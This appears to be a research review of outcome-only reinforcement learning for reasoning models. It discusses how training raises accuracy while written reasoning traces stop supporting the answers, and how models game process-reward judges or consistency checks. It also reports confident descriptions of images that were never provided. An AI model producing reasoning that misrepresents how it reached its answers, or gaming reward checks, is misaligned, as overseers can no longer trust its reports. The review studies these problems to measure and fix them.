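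When sound traces are rare, small samples can miss them. In the example, only 5% of responses to the hard question are both right and sound. If GRPO samples groups of five, about 70% of the groups with at least one right answer contain no sound trace, so updates from those groups reinforce only unsound ones. These imbalances average out if each update is small and the model's responses stay varied, but training can reduce the variety before that happens.

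Dymetman explains that with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, a model that always repeats one right response scores as well as one that keeps the full range of right responses. A small penalty favors the full range in principle, but a real model may be unable to represent it, and concentrating on a few right responses is easier. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences, choosing each token after the first based only on the one before it, and earns a reward if the first and last tokens match. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, although nine were valid. A more flexible model that could represent the ideal solution also collapsed when β was small, because of the path that training took.

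Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about step size and response length, that GRPO and two of its relatives tend to concentrate on one strategy (a group of traces that rise and fall together) per question. A fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this concentration to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. Some developers omit the penalty.

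Concentration could make the reasoning behind a model's right answers more or less sound, depending on which traces survive. If chance alone decided between sound and unsound traces on the hard question, the sound ones would survive about one time in five, matching their starting share. Valid methods might survive more often because other questions reinforce them, but short, formulaic shortcuts might be easier to learn.

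Format rewards depend on the trace as well as the answer, so they too can change the mix of sound and unsound traces. At the β in the example, half a point for correct tags triples the odds of a tagged response against an untagged one with the same answer. This doesn't affect soundness if tagged and untagged traces are equally sound. But if careful traces are long and often reach the length limit before the tags are closed, a format reward would make careful traces less likely.

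Training might also change the answer without changing the trace. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this adds less to the KL penalty than changing the trace would, because the penalty adds up over tokens and an answer has far fewer tokens than a trace. The argument concerns rewards for agreeing with the majority of sampled answers, and it holds only if the trace doesn't largely determine the answer. If a trace gives an answer a 1% chance, making the model always write that answer adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, of KL. If a quarter of the model's responses were already right, shifting to those responses adds only log 4, or about 1.4 nats. Training is therefore most likely to produce answers that don't follow from their traces when the model rarely writes a trace that leads to the right answer. Audits of training runs have measured how often this happens.

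### Unsound traces as errors in the reward

One can also treat answer matching as a noisy test for sound reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, notes that if the reward is meant for valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. In the example, every sound response to the hard question passes this test, but so do 21% of the unsound ones.

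*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that bad responses disappear under RLVR whenever the test passes good responses more often than bad ones, so the test's errors slow training but don't change where it ends up. This result assumes that the test's errors on bad responses are random. Under answer matching they are not, because an unsound trace that ends in the right answer always earns full reward. In the ideal optimum for the hard question, the total share of unsound responses falls from 95% to 85%, and no choice of β could bring it below 80%.

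Tests of systematic errors have given mixed results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the damage from rewarding a particular unwanted behavior depended mainly on how common the behavior was at the start and how well it aligned with the true goal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring false positives from weak automated checks and found that training did not amplify them in any of three model families, and slightly reduced them in one. So a flawed check need not make a model worse, but unsound traces may be a harder case, because most correct answers to difficult questions can come from such traces from the start.

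### Can outcomes replace step labels?

The best-known theoretical case for outcome rewards comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They consider a process of H steps in which each action a_h, taken in state s_h, earns a hidden reward. The learner sees only the total at the end. It fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals, then uses these fitted rewards for training. For any new model π, the gap between its predicted and true expected total reward is at most, up to a constant,

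$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. The data consist of n recorded sequences from an earlier model π_off, and |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C_sa measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model and the earlier one take any given action in any given state.

By this bound, twice as many steps require about eight times as much data for the same precision, which is a real but manageable increase. Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole sequences, which can differ enormously. If a new model doubles the probability of one action at each of 20 steps, and the actions don't affect later states, the whole sequence becomes about a million times more likely, while C_sa is only 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data are statistically not much worse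 than step labels, and they prove a similar bound for DPO.

Coverage is a demanding assumption for language models. When each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the entire response. C_sa is then essentially the whole-sequence ratio, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, so the advantage disappears. The advantage could return if many wordings with the same meaning counted as one state, such as every way of writing that 53 occurs three times. The theorem also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and its DPO version requires the ideal optimum to be among the models that training can reach.

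Even with perfect coverage, the theorem guarantees only that the learner can predict and improve the *total reward*. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, the total reward is accuracy. On the laps question, taking the middle value earns 1 every time, so the fitted rewards can be as high for this shortcut as for counting correctly, and the theorem does not treat this as an error. Extending the guarantee to soundness would require outcome labels that reflect whether the trace was sound, which more right-or-wrong labels cannot provide.

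Guessing is a smaller problem for outcome data than a shortcut that usually reaches the right answer. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so over many questions guessing would score well below a sound method that succeeds 85% of the time. A text shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time would outscore the sound method, even though the sound method's failures might all come from misreading images. Labels on each step could still give the sound method the higher score, but outcome data can do so only if the training questions make the shortcut fail often enough.

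Other results show that learning from outcomes can require much more data, even when the outcome measures the right thing. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to learners that collect their own data, but also constructed a two-step problem where outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback as the number of reward parameters grows. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studied processes in which information about early steps shrinks by a constant factor at each later step. In one of its examples, where 85% of the information survives each step, 10,000 outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 47 places from the end. Sampling more responses per question helps only a little when their outcomes are correlated.

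Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage worsens exponentially with length. But Emadi's model favors outcome rewards in another way, by assuming that success on a reasoning task requires every step to be correct. Under that assumption, a right answer would show that the whole trace is correct, yet a model can mistake the median for the mode and still answer correctly.

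### Tasks that cannot be solved without reasoning

The case for outcome rewards is stronger where no shortcut exists. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a small text-only model on a puzzle with two chains of linked points. The model is given a starting point and has to name the end of the chain that point belongs to. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth cannot reliably solve long versions in a single step, but it can if it writes out intermediate points.

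Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training on the final answer alone leads this model to follow the chain point by point. A model that moves back and forth along the right chain before reaching its end can earn the same reward, so the preference for the direct route comes from how training proceeds. The result also depends on having enough training puzzles that start near the end of a chain. The model then learns the method and applies it to longer chains. Otherwise, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow.

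This result shows that outcome rewards can produce valid reasoning. How much it applies to a multimodal benchmark depends on how many questions a model can answer without the intended reasoning. GPT-4 scored above chance on MMMU without images, which suggests that some questions can be answered this way.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this dependence. They trained text models to judge other models' solutions. Each model writes a trace Z, labels the steps of the solution as valid or not, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only this last prediction earns a reward. Let D be whether the answer is right, Y the true validity of the steps, R the model's internal representation before it writes anything, and P_e its error rate. Then

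$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\geq\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the trace adds about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the validity of every step is known.

Suppose the last term is zero and the model's error rate is 10%. If the model can predict the outcome with only 50% accuracy before it writes its trace, the trace must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If it can already predict the outcome with 85% accuracy, the minimum falls to 0.14 bits. At 90% the minimum is zero, so a shortcut as accurate as the trained model removes the guarantee. The information also concerns the solution under review, so the bound doesn't show that the judge's own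 trace is valid.

The method worked well in most of Fan and colleagues' experiments. After training on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong, one 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step in a mathematical solution. Training improved another model's step labels by 13.9 points when it wrote a trace, but by only 0.7 points when it had to label without one. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became more accurate on outcomes, while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned to predict that a solution was wrong without properly working out where.

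## Training runs in which the reasoning was audited

The ideal optimum does not change the mix of reasoning traces behind each answer. To see what happens in practice, researchers have trained models, collected responses during training, and had a judge check whether each trace supports its answer. All the multimodal audits in this section use GRPO, not DPO.

Before there were multimodal reasoning models, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding answers with rewarding steps on text-only word problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that they found answer rewards needed fewer labels but often led to "flaky" reasoning, while step rewards substantially reduced errors in the traces.

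Several multimodal papers reported a similar problem in 2025 and proposed remedies, which *Prioritizing the Best* briefly reviews. *GRPO-CARE* and *TACO* use a reference model to help judge whether a trace supports its answer, but this signal becomes less reliable as the model being trained diverges from the reference. Answer-consistent training instead checks whether the answer stays the same when the question is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. This method works best for questions with fixed options.

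### Outcome-only training under a stricter score

Jia and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the same multimodal questions from the ViRL dataset. They rewarded one version only for correct answers and the other three for their reasoning traces as well. The test set had 500 random questions from each of five benchmarks: MathVista, MathVision and WeMath for mathematics, and MMMU and its more robust successor MMMU-Pro for general subjects.

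A judge model extracted the conclusion that each trace implied and the answer the model gave, then compared the two, ignoring differences in units and number format. This gave a stricter score than accuracy:

$$\text{reliability-conditioned accuracy} = \text{accuracy} - \frac{\text{right answers with inconsistent traces}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A response that derives −11 but gives the right answer, 10, counts toward accuracy but not toward the stricter score. Outcome-only training raised accuracy much more than it raised the stricter score.

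| Benchmark | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Stricter score, before | Stricter score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 26.2 | 28.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 |
| MathVista | 68.6 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| MMMU | 55.0 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.4 | 40.4 | 35.2 | 36.2 |
| WeMath | 58.0 | 67.4 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Average | 49.0 | 53.6 | 47.3 | 47.4 |

Across the 2,500 questions, right answers rose from 1,226 to 1,339, but right answers with consistent traces rose only from 1,182 to 1,184. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of a difference between them is about 0.9 points. The accuracy gain of 4.5 points is five times that. The true gain in right answers with consistent traces may be a point or so, but is very unlikely to be 4.5 points. The results for single benchmarks are less certain, since the standard error on 500 questions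 is about two points.

The stricter score rose at first, peaking at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Accuracy can't be lower than the stricter score, so at least 2.2 points of the 4.5-point accuracy gain had occurred by the peak. Stopping there would have produced a model that beat the starting model on both measures. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of all responses with inconsistent traces, whether the answer was right or wrong, rose from 6% to 19%.

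A shift toward harder questions, as in the two-question example, can't explain this decline. In the ideal optimum, stronger training makes right answers with consistent traces more common on every question, and wrong answers with inconsistent traces rarer. But in this run, right answers with consistent traces became less common after the peak, and wrong answers with inconsistent traces grew from about 3% of all responses before training to 13% after it. No reward favored those wrong answers, so their growth suggests that the model's answers came to depend less on its traces in general.

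The problem was worse on multiple-choice questions, which made up 1,990 of the 2,500. Accuracy on them rose from 51.8% to 55.8%, but the stricter score fell from 49.4% to 48.8%. On open-ended questions, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 44.7% and the stricter score from 38.6% to 41.6%, so about half of the accuracy gain came with consistent traces. Jia and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions the model often reasons its way to one option but gives the letter of another, or picks the option nearest to its result. On open-ended questions, it more often changes its result at the end without a new derivation. A late change is more likely to be right by luck when there are only a few options.

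How often traces and answers disagree also depends on the run and the training data. An appendix to the paper reports an outcome-only run on ViRL that ended with 52.9% accuracy and a stricter score of 49.9%, up from 47.2%. Only 8% of its responses were inconsistent. About 70% of the accuracy gain remained under the stricter score, compared with almost none in the main run. Outcome-only training therefore does not always leave the stricter score flat.

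Training on GSM8K, a set of text-only word problems, avoided the drift. Accuracy on the same multimodal questions rose from 49.1% to 52.0% and the stricter score from 47.2% to 50.7%, while inconsistent responses fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. One possible reason is that GSM8K gave the model almost no correct answers with inconsistent reasoning to learn from. In the training logs, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of the GSM8K responses it inspected as inconsistent, compared with 6% to 11% on ViRL. The result shows that outcome rewards can improve multimodal accuracy without making reasoning traces less consistent with answers. It doesn't show that images cause the inconsistency because, as Jia and colleagues point out, the two datasets differ in many other ways.

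### Adding a reward for the trace

In the other three versions, the total reward was 1 for a right answer plus a score for the trace.

| Training | Accuracy | Right but inconsistent | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Outcome only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| With process reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| With separate judging | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| With groupwise ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

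The process reward model marked each step true or false, and the trace's score was the share of steps marked true. This prevented most of the inconsistency but also nearly all of the accuracy gain. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model in training soon wrote traces unlike those the process reward model had learned from. The way they combined the rewards may also have contributed, because a wrong answer whose steps all pass earns 1, the same as a right answer whose steps all fail. The model can therefore earn reward by writing steps that look good but don't lead to the right answer.

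In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model on text-only problems and rewarded it directly for the scores it received from a process reward model. The scores rose, but the share of right answers stayed flat. Their method uses the process reward model only for questions where every sampled answer is wrong, and relies on the answer check for all other questions.

Step rewards can also raise accuracy while making traces worse. Palandye and colleagues trained a text-only model of 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, rewarding it for the share of its steps whose numbers matched those in a reference solution. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards. But when they assessed the traces for 45 questions, only 22% of the traces were logically valid, compared with 40% under outcome rewards and 56% before training. The paper's abstract claims the reverse. The sample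 is small, but the result is plausible, because a trace can contain the expected numbers and still contradict itself. A mix of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward produced 60% valid traces and 61.1% accuracy.

Jia and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open text model from OpenAI, for the separate judging in their third version. It read one response at a time and scored the reasoning from 0 to 1 for coherence, calculation and completeness. Accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only training, but the stricter score was five points higher. So two models with almost equal benchmark scores differed substantially in how often a right answer followed from its trace.

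The last version, groupwise ranking, shows the same judge all the right responses to a question at once and asks it to rank them, with ties allowed. If K responses are right, and response i beats b_i of them and ties with c_i, its raw score is

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}$$

The ranking reward is this score minus the average score of the right responses. Suppose the model writes eight responses to the laps question and four of them, A, B, C and D, are right. The judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last.

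| Response | Raw score | Ranking reward | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage, outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counts how often each number occurs | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1 |
| B and C assert that 53 is most frequent | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +0.89 | +1 |
| D takes the mode to be the middle value | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Four responses with wrong answers | – | 0 | 0 | −0.89 | −1 |

With ranking, D's advantage falls from +1 to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages D. If all eight responses had been correct, the lowest-ranked ones would have had negative advantages. The judge ranks only correct responses, so a wrong answer can't gain from a good-looking trace.

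This version had the highest accuracy and the highest stricter score. Three other ways of turning ranks into rewards gave similar results, with stricter scores of at least 53.2%. It's less clear that ranking itself caused the higher scores. The ranking prompt gives the judge the reference answer, but the prompt for separate judging doesn't. Ranking also provides a training signal on questions where every response is right, which an outcome reward doesn't, and that extra signal might have raised accuracy regardless of what the judge preferred.

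Jia and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to stability. When they repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the ranking rewards had a variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 for separate scores. But a wrong response always gets a ranking reward of zero, which lowers the average variance even if the judge is inconsistent on correct responses.

### Spatial questions

Kancheti and colleagues found a larger rise in inconsistent traces on questions about where things are in images. They fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 traces written with the help of a larger model, then trained it for 1,000 steps with the reward for answers and format described earlier. Average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.2%, while the share of responses with inconsistent traces rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The abstract gives the final share as 24.5%, but the main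 text and results tables give 26.1%.

The starting point makes the accuracy gain look larger than it is. Before fine-tuning, the original model scored 59.7% when prompted to reason and 64.2% when it answered directly. The final model was only one point better than the original model answering directly. That difference could be due to chance, since the standard error of the seven-benchmark average is about 0.8 points under the same assumption about disagreements between models.

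Training may have taught the model to give the answer it would have given directly, regardless of its trace. That would explain both trends, since accuracy would return to about 64% and traces would often disagree with answers. The results on individual benchmarks only partly fit this hypothesis. Inconsistency was worst on MindCube, whose questions involve several images, with 57% of traces not supporting the answers. Yet the trained model scored 41.7% there, well above the 35.1% for direct answering, so training added something on that benchmark. On OmniSpatial, where 44% of traces were inconsistent, the trained model scored 40.9%, below the 45.2% for direct answering. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would test the hypothesis better than comparing averages.

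### Constraints instead of a mixed reward

Kancheti and colleagues tried two simple ways of adding trace quality to the reward. The first split the reward into equal thirds for a right answer, a right answer with a consistent trace, and correct format combined with accurate bounding boxes (the rectangles a model draws around the objects it mentions). The second gave credit for a right answer only if the trace was consistent, and scaled the credit for format by the accuracy of the boxes.

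The first method reduced inconsistency to 4.2%, with accuracy at 65.0%. The 0.2-point loss of accuracy is much smaller than the standard error, though Kancheti and colleagues describe it as a sacrifice. The second method cut accuracy to 63.5% and still left 19.6% of responses inconsistent. Adding the rewards together had already removed most of the inconsistency, but it didn't raise accuracy.

Their own method, Faithful GRPO, maximizes the usual reward subject to minimum levels of trace quality. A judge checks consistency, and 95% of right answers should pass. Another check covers each sentence that makes a claim about the image, with a target of 95% accurate claims. The third compares the model's bounding boxes with annotated ones where these exist. Each constraint k has a multiplier λ_k that sets how much it matters, and training adjusts the multiplier after each batch:

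$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_k \le 5$$

Here τ_k is the target and c̄_k is the average score in the batch. All the multipliers start at 1. If only 75% of the right answers in a batch are consistent, the consistency multiplier rises by 0.01, so 100 such batches would take it from 1 to 2. When the score exceeds the target, the multiplier falls again. The method normalizes each score within its group of responses before adding them:

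$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C\hat{A}_C + \lambda_S\hat{A}_S + \lambda_G\hat{A}_G$$

where C stands for consistency, S for the accuracy of sentences and G for the accuracy of boxes.

Suppose two of five responses are right, one with a consistent trace and one without. Both have an advantage of 1.22 from the answer alone, as in the earlier laps example. If the method normalizes consistency over just the two right responses, they get +1 and −1. With a multiplier of 1 on the consistency term, the totals are 2.22 and 0.22, so training still makes the inconsistent response slightly more likely. Once the multiplier passes 1.22, the inconsistent response's total becomes negative, and training makes it less likely even though its answer is right.

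Separate normalization puts the signals on a common scale, so that a reward with large differences between responses doesn't swamp one with small differences. Kancheti and colleagues say that it stops the quality signal from cancelling out when all responses to a question get the same score, but it can't, because the separately normalized advantage is then zero too.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
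|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 64.2 | – |
| Outcome only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Rewards added | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Rewards multiplied | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Consistency constraint only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| All constraints, fixed multipliers | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| All constraints, adjusted multipliers | 67.2 | 1.7 |

The full method gained two points of accuracy over outcome-only training, about two and a half standard errors. The last three rows differ by a point or less, so there is only weak evidence that adjusting the multipliers helps. Training with the multipliers fixed at 1 produced most of the improvement.

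The consistency results are much clearer. During training, the method checked consistency only on right answers, so that the model couldn't satisfy the constraint with coherent wrong ones. The 1.7% figure also covers wrong answers, so the model learned to answer in line with its trace even in responses that training had never scored for consistency.

Visual grounding improved less. The share of accurate visual claims rose from 72.7% with outcome-only training to 86.0% with Faithful GRPO, still short of the 95% target. On MindCube it rose from 37.3% to 60.1%. A trace usually makes several visual claims. If errors were independent, about 80% of traces with five claims would contain at least one error after outcome-only training, compared with 53% after Faithful GRPO.

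### Counting inconsistent traces

Jia and colleagues' 6.2% counts only right answers with inconsistent traces, while Kancheti and colleagues' 26.1% counts every inconsistent response. By the second definition, 19% of the responses from Jia and colleagues' outcome-only model are inconsistent.

Converting in the other direction requires knowing what share of the inconsistent responses had right answers. That share determines whether outcome-only training helped or hurt. In Jia and colleagues' run, it was about a third. If that also held for the spatial questions, the stricter score would have risen from 55.2% to 56.5%. But *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share was about two thirds for one of its models on CVBench, which supplied two of the seven spatial benchmarks. With that share, the stricter score would have fallen from 52.8% to 47.8%.

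Faithful GRPO beats the outcome-only model on the stricter score, however many inconsistent responses had right answers. Even if all of Faithful GRPO's did, its stricter score would be 65.4%, slightly higher than the outcome-only model's plain accuracy.

### Other models and tasks

Cao and colleagues come closest to a replication. They used GRPO to train four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and had GPT-5 check about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training. Their definition of inconsistency is broader because it also counts traces that never reach a conclusion. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. It was generally lower on tasks that mainly require looking than on mathematics and puzzles.

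The most extreme result came from the smallest model. After outcome-only training, it correctly answered 51.1% of the questions in PuzzleVQA, which ask for the missing element in a visual pattern. The judge found that every one of its traces was inconsistent with the answer or reached no conclusion, so the correct answers didn't come from conclusions the model had written down.

To fix this, Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-5's verdicts and used its score as an additional reward, normalized separately much as in Faithful GRPO. On PuzzleVQA, their newer 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% with outcome-only training and 76.6% with the consistency reward, but right answers with consistent traces rose 11 points, from 62.6% to 73.6%.

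Their results on MathVision are harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 13.0% to 17.0% with the consistency reward, but the outcome-only model's inconsistency is 15.8% in one table and works out to 60.7% from another. The first figure excludes responses without a usable trace and answer, which may explain the gap. Responses to mathematics problems were limited to 512 tokens, so many could have been cut off. If so, some of the accuracy gain might come from the model finishing its responses more often.

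In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026), the model sees a photograph taken from a person's point of view, reads what the person wants to do, and answers by drawing a box around a suitable object. The reward depends on how well this box overlaps the correct one, so the model can be rewarded for boxing the right tray even if it calls the tray a bucket in its reasoning.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward and compared its responses to 10,000 questions before and after. Training corrected 539 boxes and made 402 previously correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 61.4% to 62.7%. Of the newly correct boxes, 85, or 15.8%, were paired with the wrong object name, compared with 6.5% of the correct boxes before training. The newly correct boxes were probably on harder questions, where wrong names may have been more common even before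 training. A comparison over all questions avoids this problem. Responses with both the right box and the right name rose by 0.4 points, less than a third of the gain in boxes alone. The study scored the name in the model's answer, not the reasoning trace, so this is only an indirect measure of reasoning.

Their remedy rewards the trace without using a judge. After the model writes a trace, the method replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and gives more reward the more probable the model finds that answer. A second reward multiplies this probability by the overlap of the model's own box with the reference box, less a small margin. The second reward didn't help alone, but the two together raised the share of responses with the right box and name from 61.4% to 63.7% on ordinary requests and from 54.4% to 56.5% on unusual ones. A high probability doesn't prove that the trace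 mattered, though, because the model might have favored the reference answer without it.

These multimodal studies all trained models from the Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL families, with at most 7 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model with their 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model started with a smaller share of inconsistent right answers, but the share grew in both during training. The increase might be smaller in larger models, but two sizes from one family are too few to predict this for models many times larger.

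### Consistent traces can still be wrong

A model can satisfy a consistency reward by changing its answers to fit its traces, even when those traces lead to wrong answers. Cao and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini. On CVBench, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%. The share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

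A model can also change its conclusion to fit its answer without improving the reasoning that leads to it. In one example that Cao and colleagues present as a success, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The outcome-only model writes that the cone looks smaller and must be farther away, then correctly answers "traffic cone". The model trained for consistency also writes that the cone looks smaller, but then writes that its "size and position" suggest it is closer. The cone's position near the bottom of the picture is a fair reason to think so, but its smaller size is not. The trace passes a consistency check despite this flaw because its conclusion now matches the answer.

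The check also misses coherent reasoning traces about things that aren't in the image. In Jia and colleagues' study, the judge that provided the rewards couldn't see the image, and its instructions for separate judging said not to penalize details that might plausibly come from the image. An invented measurement would usually pass. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, their stricter score therefore removes only one kind of right answer with unsound reasoning.

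Good grounding doesn't guarantee consistency either. TreeVGR, a published model that Kancheti and colleagues also tested, made accurate visual claims 81.9% of the time, but 26.0% of its responses were inconsistent. A trace can also be both poorly grounded and inconsistent, yet still be followed by a right answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the model repeats a false statement planted in its prompt and then answers correctly.

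### Ranking right answers in preference pairs

The idea behind groupwise ranking also applies to DPO. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) trains a model to judge which of two generated images is better and explain why. When two of its sampled judgments are both right, a stronger model picks the one with the better reasoning, people verify the choice, and the pair goes into ordinary DPO training. The model therefore trains on comparisons between right responses, which answer matching leaves out.

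With fixed preference pairs, developers need to judge each stored trace only once, so they can use better judges or human review. But they can check only traces that exist before training starts. In Jia and colleagues' main run, most of the inconsistency appeared after step 60, so developers reviewing the starting model's responses would have found few of the inconsistent traces that later became common.

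## Taking the image away, in testing and in training

A judge that reads only text can't tell whether a trace describes the image the model received or an invented one. Removing the image avoids this problem because nobody has to read the trace. Removing it at test time shows how much of a score a model can earn without it, while training without images and restoring them for the test shows how much of a gain came from learning to use them. The two results can differ, because a model may need the image to answer a question and still have learned nothing from the images it trained on. Most of the training evidence below comes from GRPO, some from supervised training, and none from DPO.

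### Scores without an image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image or video benchmarks. They asked every question with its images and again without them, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

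The models seldom pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image the model never received. They wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, from X-rays to license plates, and every leading model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. These descriptions read just like descriptions of real images, so visual detail in a reasoning trace is weak evidence that the model used the image.

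A benchmark's wording can also contain more clues to the answers than people notice. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already seen the test questions. More probably, it learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A multimodal model trained on the same questions with the X-rays could learn those patterns too, which would raise its score even if it got no better at reading X-rays.

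The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. They suggest that a model told to guess stops using patterns it would otherwise exploit. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which could have changed the answers. Either way, a text-only baseline obtained by asking a model to guess may understate how well it can do from the text alone.

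### Correcting for lucky guesses

Part of the 70% to 80% of accuracy that remains without the images is luck, so a share that high doesn't show that the images hardly mattered. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model gets 80% of them right with the scans, random guessing would still get about 50% right, or 63% of the model's accuracy.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected from guessing before they take the ratio:

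$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here a_image and a_blind are the model's accuracy with and without the image. The chance level c is the average of 1/k for multiple-choice questions with k options, and zero for free-form answers. A result of 1 means the model does equally well without the image, and 0 means it does no better than chance without the image. Ye and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any further training.

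| Benchmark | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Chance (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MathVista, free-form | 50.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
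| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

After correction for chance, the model keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy without the image on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, as on BLINK, a test of visual perception. The raw ratios for the two tests are similar. The estimate for BLINK is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.45) because the model beats chance by so little even with the image, but its interval doesn't overlap with the one for MathVerse (0.57 to 0.74).

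The correction requires a sensible chance level. HallusionBench has yes-or-no answers, and treating them as free-form gives a ratio of 0.79, while setting chance at 50% gives −0.26.

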